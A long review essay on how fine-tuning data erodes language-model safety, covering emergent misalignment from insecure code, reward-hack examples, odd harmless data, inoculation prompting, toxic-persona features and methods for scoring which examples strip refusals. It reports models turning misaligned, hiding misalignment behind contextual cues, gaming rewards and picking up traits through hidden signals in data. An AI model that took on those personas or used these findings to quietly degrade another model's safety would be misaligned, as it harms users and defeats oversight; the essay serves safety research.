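Even data added to make a model safer can make it less safe. Zhang and colleagues mixed a random 1% from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, into their task data, and Llama 3's average rate of unsafe answers rose from 20.2% to 59.2%. With the same amount from another safety dataset, Aegis, the rate fell to 7.5%. BeaverTails contains harmful answers as well as safe ones, and the researchers attribute the damage to poor-quality examples. The effect of the BeaverTails examples also depended on the task. They raised the rate from 16.5% to 79.2% with commonsense reasoning data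 but barely changed it with translation data.

Auditors who read examples one at a time can also miss what the examples imply together. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans said his team had added 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a person's favourite soup or composer, to a model's training data. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him.

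### Harmless but strange data

The damage described so far is mostly loss of refusals. Ordinary harmless data rarely causes emergent misalignment, as the control datasets of correct answers showed. The harmless datasets that seem to cause it are all unusual in some way.

The School of Reward Hacks dataset contains examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was supposed to check, on innocent tasks such as writing poems or simple code. According to the essay *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on this data went on to fantasise about establishing dictatorships and to encourage harmful actions. Whether the data is harmless is debatable, because the assistant in the examples is cheating. Training on such examples also doesn't always have this effect. In OpenAI's experiment,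 programming answers that cheated didn't raise GPT-4o's score on the main misalignment test.

Unpopular aesthetic preferences are a clearer example of harmless data that can damage safety. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to open-ended questions about topics such as music and architecture, in which the assistant expressed an unpopular preference. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time to the questions from the original insecure-code experiment. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code had given misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

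Popular preferences caused notably less misalignment than unpopular ones expressed in the same contexts and with the same force. Unpopular preferences still had an effect when the assistant stated them mildly and explained them at length, and the results held for Qwen2.5-32B. These results are good evidence that the unpopularity mattered, and not just having opinions.

It's less clear what the model learned. A reader of the post asked whether its answers were evil or merely unpopular. Flat-Earth theory and selling fake designer handbags are both unpopular, so a model that had learned to say unpopular things might score as misaligned without having become broadly malicious. The reader proposed testing the model on opinions that are ethical but unpopular, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

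Woodruff chose the preferences after noticing that models with emergent misalignment tended to share them, so the result may not extend to every unpopular preference. He argues that very little could have passed from those models to the new one, since only the preferences came from them and another model wrote the questions and answers.

A commenter on that post asked whether any junk data would have the same effect. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a post from August 2025, tested this with 250 training examples with scatological answers, generated by Claude 4 Sonnet. A model trained on them became misaligned to some degree, more than one trained on a control set without the toilet humour.

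That comparison isn't quite fair. The original model assigned much lower probability to the scatological answers than to the control answers, so the training error on the scatological data started about twice as high, and both errors ended at about the same level. Training on the scatological data therefore had to change the model more. Fine-tuning of any kind can also produce misaligned answers 1% or 2% of the time, which matters when the effect is small.

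A follow-up, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, kept the scatological theme but rewrote the examples in non-dual language, a spiritual style that avoids dividing the self from the world. Misaligned outputs fell notably, so the theme itself looks less important. Swearing has an effect of its own, according to *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*.

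These last experiments are informal, mostly quick tests by individuals. They also share the scoring problem that Woodruff's reader raised, which is that a judge model may mistake crude or eccentric answers for malicious ones. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* began as an attempt to find out whether real harmless datasets cause the effect, and became a critique of how researchers measure it. For a company with ordinary data, the loss of refusals is a better-documented risk than emergent misalignment.

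## Is the damage due to topic, or to framing, format and unfamiliarity?

A dataset's topic predicts damage poorly, though it is the easiest property to label. Fine-tuning on incorrect medical advice misaligned GPT-4o, but fine-tuning on correct medical advice did not. In the Kent studies, attack descriptions did far less harm once a model had rewritten them with warnings. Researchers have therefore looked at other properties: the purpose behind a request, the format of the answer, how unfamiliar the answer is to the model, and how closely the data resembles the original safety training. Another explanation is that bad data brings out a malicious character that the model learned in pre-training.

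The experiments on purpose, format and character mostly measured emergent misalignment, while the main experiments on unfamiliarity and resemblance measured compliance with harmful requests. An explanation for one outcome may not apply to the other.

### The same code, requested for a good reason

Betley and colleagues tested whether the user's purpose matters by keeping the answers in their insecure-code dataset and changing the requests. In the new requests, the user asks for vulnerable code and gives a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a class. Training on this control dataset caused far less misalignment than training on the original data.

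Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained on the control data still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. The purpose stated in the control data kept the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects, at least on the usual test.

Tan and colleagues got a similar effect by adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the system prompt of every training example and removing it for testing. GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code, but its misalignment on other subjects almost disappeared. A sentence about code with subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that described a model writing code, without mentioning errors, did not. This suggests that the added text has to describe the bad behaviour.

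They argue that the description works by making the bad answers less surprising. Training changes a model most where its predictions are furthest from the target answers. A model told to be malicious already gives insecure code a higher probability, so training has less to change. The method also works on harmless habits. When the team trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, the model picked up both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

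However, a stated purpose may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset with seven seeds and confirmed that it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. One model answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note, so the note alone doesn't cause such answers. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, which suggests that the effect depends on the model.

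The sentence about a malicious assistant has the same weakness. Models trained with it gave misaligned answers even under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model and a model trained on secure code did not.

For a company with security training material, these results support using examples in which the user openly asks for the flawed code or attack description and says why. But the company should also test the model with prompts that resemble the training data, because users of a security tool will often write such prompts and could expose a hidden problem in normal use.

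Stating a purpose in the training data may not preserve a model's refusals either. The models that Tan and colleagues trained with the malicious sentence gave slightly more harmful answers on a test of harmful requests than those trained without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Training on thousands of requests with respectable excuses could also teach a model to accept any excuse. This is speculative, but the educational control doesn't rule it out.

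### The same content as advice or as code

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of three datasets and tried to keep the content the same. They turned bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences into code. For example, a medical question about blood donation became a function with fields for the donor's exercise and supplements. They also turned insecure code into conversations in which a user asks how to do something and gets unsafe advice.

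On the usual questions, code versions caused less misalignment than advice versions in every model and dataset tested, with an average drop of 52.5%. Format may therefore explain much of the gap between bad advice and insecure code, which at first looked like a difference in topic.

The rewriting probably changed more than the format, though. In one printed example, the advice version of the insecure code has the assistant tell the user that fixing the flaw is "unnecessary fussiness", while the code version contains the same flaw without that claim. Similarly, an assistant that wrongly answers whether someone can donate blood misleads that person, while a function that returns the wrong answer doesn't mislead anyone in particular. The advice versions may do more damage because they portray a more dishonest assistant.

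The format of the test also matters. When Betley and colleagues asked their insecure-code models to answer in a Python template, misaligned answers became more common in all of them, including models that had seemed unaffected. According to Dubiński and colleagues, cues from the coding context raise GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. Li and colleagues tested both their code and advice versions on ordinary chat questions, which are more like the advice. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the code does less damage or whether chat questions fail to detect the damage it does. Testing both versions on both chat and code-formatted questions would help settle this.

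Chat-style tests can miss much of the misalignment caused by mixed datasets. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the system prompt told it to answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rate was 22.3%.

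### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue more generally that misalignment spreads furthest to prompts that resemble the training data. They tested this with a measure of distance that uses only the original model, so it can be calculated before fine-tuning:

1. Run each training prompt through the original model. At one of the middle layers, record the activations, a long list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, at the last token of the prompt.
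2. Average these lists to get a centre point, μ.
3. Record the same kind of list, x, for a test prompt. Its distance from the training data is 1 − (x · μ) / (‖x‖ ‖μ‖). The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A prompt with a similarity of 0.9 therefore has a distance of 0.1.
4. Fine-tune the model, ask it the test prompts, and have a judge model score each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil).
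5. Sort the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20, and calculate the correlation between distance and the average score of each group.

The test set had 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Prompts further from the training data tended to get less harmful answers. The Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models, so the pattern was a result of fine-tuning.

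The correlation of −0.73 overstates how precise the prediction is. Averaging over groups of prompts removes much of the random variation, so the correlation for single prompts would probably be weaker. Each result also comes from the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers gave negative correlations too. The judge's scores correlated with a human's at only about 0.60 on 200 answers.

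Distance may also be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, and they give a model more room to be harmful. This can't explain the result for insecure code, which showed no strong link between open-endedness and distance. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could also change the harmfulness of the answers a great deal, but distance barely predicted those changes, with correlations of −0.06 to −0.12.

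Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give partial support from a separate experiment. They predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in a model's scores after fine-tuning, using only its activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning. But they didn't measure distance from the training data, so their result shows only that vulnerable prompts are partly recognisable in advance.

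A more basic limit is that the correlation compares test prompts for one fine-tuned model. The distance measure therefore helps predict where the damage will appear, but not which of two datasets will do more damage overall.

Topic seems to play a role, because a shared topic is one way for a test prompt to resemble the training data. Even a harmless topic such as fish can become a cue for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they changed the question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

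### Training a model on its own answers

Fine-tuning might also damage safety because the new answers are unlike what the model would have written. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with 14,624 questions from each of two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They trained some copies on the original answers and others on the model's own answers to the same questions. They repeated every run with five random seeds and tested each version on 440 unsafe requests.

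Training on the model's own answers did much less damage on both datasets. With the Dolly questions, the model became a little safer after one pass through the data but ended slightly less safe than it began. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the newness of the content, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning, causes most of the damage. They describe the original answers as human-written, but another language model wrote Alpaca's, so human authorship is not what makes data damaging.

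The best objection is that a model has almost nothing to learn from its own answers. Suppose that the answers *a* to a request *u* are a fair sample of what the model would write. At the start of training, the average push on its weights θ is

Σ p(a | u; θ) ∇ log p(a | u; θ) = ∇ Σ p(a | u; θ) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers, and ∇ is the gradient. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, the pushes cancel out. Individual batches still move the weights a little at random, but not consistently in one direction. The experiment shows that the training procedure is fairly safe when there is little to learn. It doesn't show that familiar data would be safer than unfamiliar data if the model learned something new from both.

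The choice of model is another reason for caution. Fraser and colleagues describe Llama-3.2-1B as instruction-tuned, but their paper links to the version Meta released without instruction tuning. If they used that version, there was little safety training for fine-tuning to degrade.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by Qwen3-32B. So that training on its own answers would still change GPT-4.1, they discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a". Every training example had a system prompt describing the habit of answering trivia wrongly. With that prompt in place, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Training on the model's own answers also led to less misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1,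 but not in Qwen3-32B.

A model can become misaligned by training on text that it wrote. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o with wrong advice that it had written. However, GPT-4o wrote that advice because the researchers had asked for wrong answers, and the training data left out that request. Without the request, the advice would have been an improbable reply. The probability that a model gives to an answer in the context where it appears is therefore a better measure of unfamiliarity than whether the model wrote the answer. In a further experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, Dubiński and colleagues found more of this hidden misalignment when the training answers were less probable.

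This could also explain why framing works, since a stated purpose makes a bad answer more probable. But improbable answers can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues' o3-mini became misaligned when it was rewarded for answers it had generated itself. Improbability also doesn't determine what a model learns. GPT-4.1 was trained on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which are very unfamiliar, and it learned to write in Spanish and capitals. Perhaps unfamiliarity affects how much a model changes, while the content of the answers affects the direction of the change.

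The source of fine-tuning data can matter even when its content looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers, and researchers removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

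### Signs of a toxic character

Pre-training text includes villains, internet trolls and sarcastic advice columnists, and a model learns to imitate them all. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that training on wrong answers strengthens the model's tendency to imitate these characters, because imitating them makes wrong answers more likely. The model then shows the characters' other habits too, so one trained on bad car advice may also recommend robbing a bank.

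To look for such characters, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data and picked out the 1,000 that had risen most, out of 2.1 million. They then tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction *d* to the activations while the model runs:

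new activations = old activations + c × d

A positive *c* strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Ten features had an especially strong effect on misalignment. The most powerful, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The researchers limited the steering so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

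Steering is better evidence than a correlation because researchers change the feature and observe the effect. The feature also rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, but the researchers had selected it partly because it rose in many of the same models, which weakens this evidence.

The written reasoning of o3-mini contains more direct hints of a character. After training with rewards for bad answers, the reasoning sometimes described the model as "AntiGPT" or as having a "bad boy" persona. The original model's reasoning more often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

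Li and colleagues dispute that one general direction explains emergent misalignment. They extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model's activations, then used cosine similarity to compare the directions from different datasets.

| Model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
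| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular preferences as code | −0.12 |

Fine-tuning on datasets in a similar format produced similar directions, even when one dataset contained dangerous medical advice and the other contained expressions of fondness for out-of-tune recorders. Changing the format made the directions less similar. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered that rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

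These results are a serious problem for the claim that every dataset produces the same misalignment direction. They are weaker evidence against OpenAI's account, because Li and colleagues used a different method and different models, and didn't test the toxic persona feature. Wang and colleagues had also found that different data activated different combinations of features. Obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement, and insecure code activated the most distinctive combination.

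Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. Averaged over four models, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.75) but hardly at all with the evil instruction (−0.08). They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general change of character. But the correlation with the evil instruction varied widely between models. It was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma. The results would also fit a character that appears more readily in some contexts than in others.

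### Resemblance to the original safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that fine-tuning damages safety more when the new data resembles the model's original safety-training data. Because companies rarely publish that data, the researchers safety-trained two Llama-2 models themselves. For each fine-tuning task, they used the 5,000 safety examples whose activations were most similar to those of the task data, the 5,000 least similar, or 5,000 chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on the task.

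The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning. SAMSum is a set of chat conversations with summaries.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B, most similar | 7B, random | 7B, least similar | 13B, most similar | 13B, random | 13B, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 list-style instructions | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 80.7 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
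| Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model with the most similar safety data ended up less safe than the one with the least similar data. The exception was the 7B model trained on openly harmful examples. But many of the gaps are small. Judging by the scores, the test probably had about 300 requests, so a one-point difference is only about three answers.

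The largest gap, 10.3 points for the 13B model on SAMSum, partly existed before fine-tuning. The 13B models with the most similar safety data started with an average of 16.7% harmful answers, compared with 10.3% for those with the least similar. Subtracting this initial 6.4-point difference from the gap leaves a difference in degradation of about four points.

The amount of safety data mattered at least as much as its similarity. After training on Alpaca, the 7B model gave harmful answers 44.7% of the time with the 5,000 most similar safety examples, 45.3% with the 1,000 least similar, and 32.3% with the full set of about 7,700. The most similar examples may also have been less varied, which could narrow the safety training regardless of the task.

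Similarity to safety data can't explain the damage by itself. Refusals of harmful requests are about as similar to safety data as fine-tuning data can be, yet adding them usually protects a model. If similarity does matter, it is probably because the fine-tuning data pairs similar requests with a different kind of answer.

### Where the explanations conflict

One explanation attributes the damage to data that is unfamiliar to the model, and another to data that resembles what it has already seen. The two are compatible because a request can resemble those in the safety training while its answer is one the model would rarely give. Openly harmful examples fit this description, as do harmless requests that a model used to refuse, which did a lot of damage in *Safety Offset Learning*.

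The two accounts based on similarity also measure different things, so both could be right. Hsiung and colleagues compare the fine-tuning data with earlier safety data to explain how much damage it does. Li and colleagues compare the fine-tuning data with test prompts to explain where the damage appears.

The clearest conflict is over whether all emergent misalignment uses the same internal direction. Li and colleagues' results are strong evidence against this, though they are consistent with several malicious characters that different datasets bring out to different degrees. The effect of framing is also disputed. If a stated purpose removes the malice from the data, a model should stay safe whatever the prompt. The 7.1% rate in GPT-4.1 shows that it doesn't always, so at least part of the benefit comes from confining the misalignment to certain contexts.

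Purpose, format and topic can all act as cues of this kind, so it is hard to show that any of them causes the damage itself. No published study appears to have varied purpose, format and the probability of the answers separately in the same data. Malware examples, for example, often look like code or technical instructions, while phishing examples look like ordinary emails. A test made of chat questions could therefore make phishing data look more damaging than malware data, even if both had changed the model equally.

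## Do category labels predict damage better than individual examples do?

A category label gives every example in a group the same rating. Several research teams have scored each example before training, mostly using signals from inside the model. They used these scores to find small subsets of ordinary datasets that damage safety about as much as openly harmful data when used for fine-tuning. But some scores work on one model and fail on another, and for insecure code, a category label predicts the damage better.

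### Choosing 100 examples out of thousands

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, developed the method that later studies use as a point of comparison. They worked with Llama-2-7B-Chat and two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, after using keywords to remove malicious requests and safety examples. The main version has four steps:

1. For each training example z, calculate the gradient g(z), the weight change that the example calls for. The researchers used only the first ten tokens of the answer, since these often show whether the model is refusing.
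2. Calculate the gradients for ten harmful requests about illegal activities, each paired with an answer that complies, and average them to get g_harm.
3. Do the same for those ten requests paired with safe answers, such as refusals, to get g_safe.
4. Score every training example with the formula below and select the 100 with the highest scores.

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

The dot product of two gradients is large when they point in the same direction. After one small training step on example z, the model's error on another example z′ falls by approximately η g(z) · g(z′), where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the error. If the product is positive, learning from z also makes the model slightly more likely to produce the answer in z′. Even instructions for making tea, which are among the selected Dolly examples, may therefore push a model towards answering criminal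 requests.

A version that needs less compute compares activations at the last token of each answer. It selects the examples closest to the harmful ones and doesn't use the safe answers.

The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that the model fully answered after training, according to a GPT-3.5 judge. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
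| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 examples chosen by activations | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 examples chosen by gradients | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| Full dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

The original model fully answered none of the requests. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, it fully answered 65.8% of them. The best 100 Alpaca examples did as much damage as the openly harmful ones, and about five times as much as a random sample.

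The comparison with safe answers was essential. When He and colleagues scored Alpaca only by closeness to the harmful examples, the 100 lowest-scoring examples did slightly more damage than the 100 highest, with rates of 53.1% and 46.6%. When they also subtracted closeness to the safe answers, the rate for the bottom 100 fell to 3.8%.

### Lists and maths problems

Many of the selected examples had a similar format. The top Alpaca examples ranked by activations were all lists or bullet points, and 45 of the top 100 examples ranked by gradients were requests for a list. When the researchers used hate speech instead of illegal activities as the harmful comparison, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions.

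They then tested these two labels by training on 100 random examples of each. Alpaca lists gave a rate of 39.4% and maths examples gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for a random sample of all the data. On Alpaca, then, choosing examples by the label "maths" alone could find data nearly as damaging as choosing them by gradients.

The evidence on lists is stronger because it includes a matched control. He and colleagues took random Alpaca examples and rewrote their answers as lists, for instance by adding "1." at the start. The rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that such data makes the model start a numbered list where it would have started an apology. Maths data, however, left Llama-3.1-8B's refusals intact in Cao and colleagues' experiments, so it isn't dangerous for every model.

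### Scoring examples by compliance

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, score examples by how far they would move a model towards complying with requests. They took 100 harmful requests, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses, and recorded the model's average activations for each answer. Subtracting the average for refusals from the average for compliant answers gives a compliance direction, v. The score of a training example is

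score = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

Here h is the average activation over an answer, y′ is the answer in the training data, and y is the answer the model would have given on its own. The researchers replace h(y) with the activation at the last token of the request so that they don't have to generate an answer to every request. They take all activations from the layer where the two kinds of answer are easiest to tell apart.

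The researchers trained three models separately on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples and random samples of 1,000. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Highest 1,000 | Random 1,000 | Lowest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8 | 63.8 | 36.8 | 1.5 |
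| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8 | 91.0 | 37.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 47.0 | 26.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 84.8 | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 45.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5 | 83.5 | 26.8 | 10.2 |

Two samples from the same dataset differed by 45 to 89 percentage points. In five of the six cases, the lowest-scoring examples made the model safer than before training.

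Task labels explain some of this contrast. Each Dolly example has a task label, and the high-risk examples included many more open questions, general questions and brainstorming tasks. The low-risk examples were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied text. This held for all three models. High-risk answers also tended to be longer. Nobody compared high-scoring and low-scoring examples with the same task label, so it's unclear how much the score adds to the label.

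At least one of the high-risk examples was not strictly harmless, since it explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a light bulb to get out of school. The comparisons with other methods also need care, because one of those methods has identical results for its highest-risk and lowest-risk examples in 16 of 18 tests, which looks like a copying error.

Zhang and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 between their score and GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers in a dataset are. This shows that the score measures compliance in the data, but not how accurately it predicts harm after training.

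### Forecasting a change of character

DataShield builds on *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which applies a similar calculation to character traits. The researchers find a direction in the activations that separates answers showing a trait from answers that don't. They then compare the training answers with the model's own answers along that direction. A large average difference predicts that training will strengthen the trait.

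Later work gives reason to treat such forecasts carefully. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits and measured how each copy's activations shifted. Every pair of shifts pointed at least partly in the same direction, even when the traits were behavioural opposites. About half the size of each shift lay along a single direction common to all the fine-tuned models. Movement along a trait direction could therefore partly reflect fine-tuning in general rather than the specific trait.

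*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a similar problem with a forecast based on the first training step. The forecast predicted which test prompts' scores would change most during training, but a forecast made from one dataset predicted the effects of another nearly as well. It mostly identified prompts whose scores change easily, so it is little help in deciding which data to avoid.

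### A category average depends on the sample

If every example did a fixed amount of damage, the variation across a large mixed dataset would split into two parts:

total variance = variance between category averages + average variance within categories

A category label can account only for variation between category averages. No published study appears to have measured variation both between and within categories, but results from He and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Training on 100 random examples gave rates of 8.2% for Dolly, 13.0% for Alpaca and 41.0% for the maths problems in GSM8K. Within GSM8K, the 100 highest-scoring problems gave 53.4% and the 100 lowest-scoring gave 19.4%. This gap of 34.0 percentage points is slightly larger than the 32.8-point gap between Dolly and GSM8K, the largest between datasets.

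That comparison exaggerates the variation within the category, because it sets extreme examples against averages. Even so, it shows that two fairly drawn samples of maths data could give quite different results. Suppose 2% of a category's examples cause nearly all the damage. A random sample of 100 will contain two of them on average, but about one sample in eight will contain none and one in twenty will contain at least five.

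The random GSM8K runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points around the average of 41.0%. A researcher who drew one sample and trained once could easily have reported 24% or 58%. The runs on the lowest-scoring problems used the same 100 examples every time and still varied by 16.0 points, so the random seed alone can have a large effect.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored a much larger and more varied collection in *Follow the Gradient*, the 939,343 examples of the Tulu 3 training dataset. They compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers and removed the closest 20%. For comparison, they also removed the 20% that a judge model rated least safe. The table shows how much each method removed from some of the subsets.

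| Subset of Tulu 3 | Removed by gradient score | Removed by judge model |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Persona maths | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| CodeAlpaca | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| WildChat | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| Maths problems based on GSM8K | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| Hard-coded answers | 54.2% | 87.5% |

A label carries some information about an example's gradient score. Subsets lost between 7.9% and 54.2%, whereas each would have lost about 20% if labels and scores were unrelated. But the percentages lost from the three maths subsets differed by more than a factor of two, and every subset in the table contained both high-scoring and low-scoring examples.

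Reddy and colleagues note that the judge removed almost the same share of each maths subset, and conclude that the gradients reflect differences that aren't apparent from the text. Random tie-breaking is a simpler explanation for the judge's results. The judge gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5, and the researchers broke ties at random. If nearly all the maths examples had the same score, this would remove about the same share of each subset.

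The gradient score may also partly reflect the subject of a request. Filtering by this score removed many examples from WildJailbreak, including a refusal to help with illegal pornography. Training on a refusal should improve safety, but the refusal shares its subject with harmful answers, and the score includes no comparison with safe examples to cancel out the subject's effect.

Removing the high-scoring examples made automated attacks less successful. Attacks on Qwen 3 1.7B succeeded 47.7% of the time after training on the full dataset, 37.0% with the top-scoring 20% removed, and 52.0% with a random 20% removed. Removing more than 20% wasn't better on Llama 3.2 1B, where the success rate fell from 38.0% to 30.3% with the top 20% removed but was 39.0% with 40% removed. The score was therefore useful for finding the worst examples but not for ranking the rest.

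### Rankings that fail a retest

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether example scores work across a whole dataset. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by several scores, took five groups of 1,000 examples from the top to the bottom of each ranking, and trained three models on each group. If a score predicts damage well, the models' rate of harmful answers should fall steadily from the highest-scoring group to the lowest.

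They also proposed a score, SQSD. It compares the weight change an example would produce with two reference changes, one from training on harmful answers and one from safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after training on Dolly.

| Score and model | Highest | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' gradients, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.6 | 50.4 | 35.6 | 22.2 | 16.9 |
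| He and colleagues' gradients, Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
| SQSD, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| SQSD, Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |

The gradient score from He et al. ranked the groups correctly on Llama-3.1, but on Qwen3 the group it ranked riskiest was the safest. Across the three models and two datasets, the score produced a steady fall in only one of six cases, and the activation version produced none. The retest used ten times as many examples and twice as many epochs as the original experiment, which may have affected the results. In the DataShield experiments, the same gradient score did separate high-risk from low-risk examples on all three models.

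SQSD produced a steady fall in 10 of 12 cases, but that figure is probably too favourable because the researchers used some of the results to choose the method they were testing. The score depends on which partly trained version of the model they use to calculate it. They usually chose the version most sensitive to changes in safety, but when its scores didn't predict the damage consistently, they sometimes chose another.

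Answer length can also distort gradient scores. The first token of an answer is hard to predict, and so is the end token when the answer stops unexpectedly early. In a short answer, these two tokens make up much of the average error, which makes the gradient large. When Wang and colleagues left out the step that corrects for gradient size, the gap between the highest and lowest groups on Qwen3 shrank from 68.7 points to 12.5.

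The researchers also ranked the examples with a much simpler method, an existing reward model that rates the safety of a text without using gradients. It did nearly as well as SQSD. Its average gap between the highest and lowest groups was 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for SQSD, although it ordered the groups in between less consistently.

### Do labels add anything to the scores?

A direct test would give categories a chance to differ when their scores are the same. Researchers could choose sets of maths, coding and classification examples with equal sizes and matching scores, then train a separate copy of the model on each. If the maths set still did more damage, the label would contain information that the score had missed. They should also compare high-scoring and low-scoring sets within each category, to see what the score adds to the label. With enough such sets, they could fit

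damage = a + b × average score + category effect

and check whether the category effect improves predictions for datasets left out of the fit. No published study appears to have done this. Reddy and colleagues could have added a simple version by removing the worst-looking subsets whole, up to the same 20%, and comparing the result with their filter.

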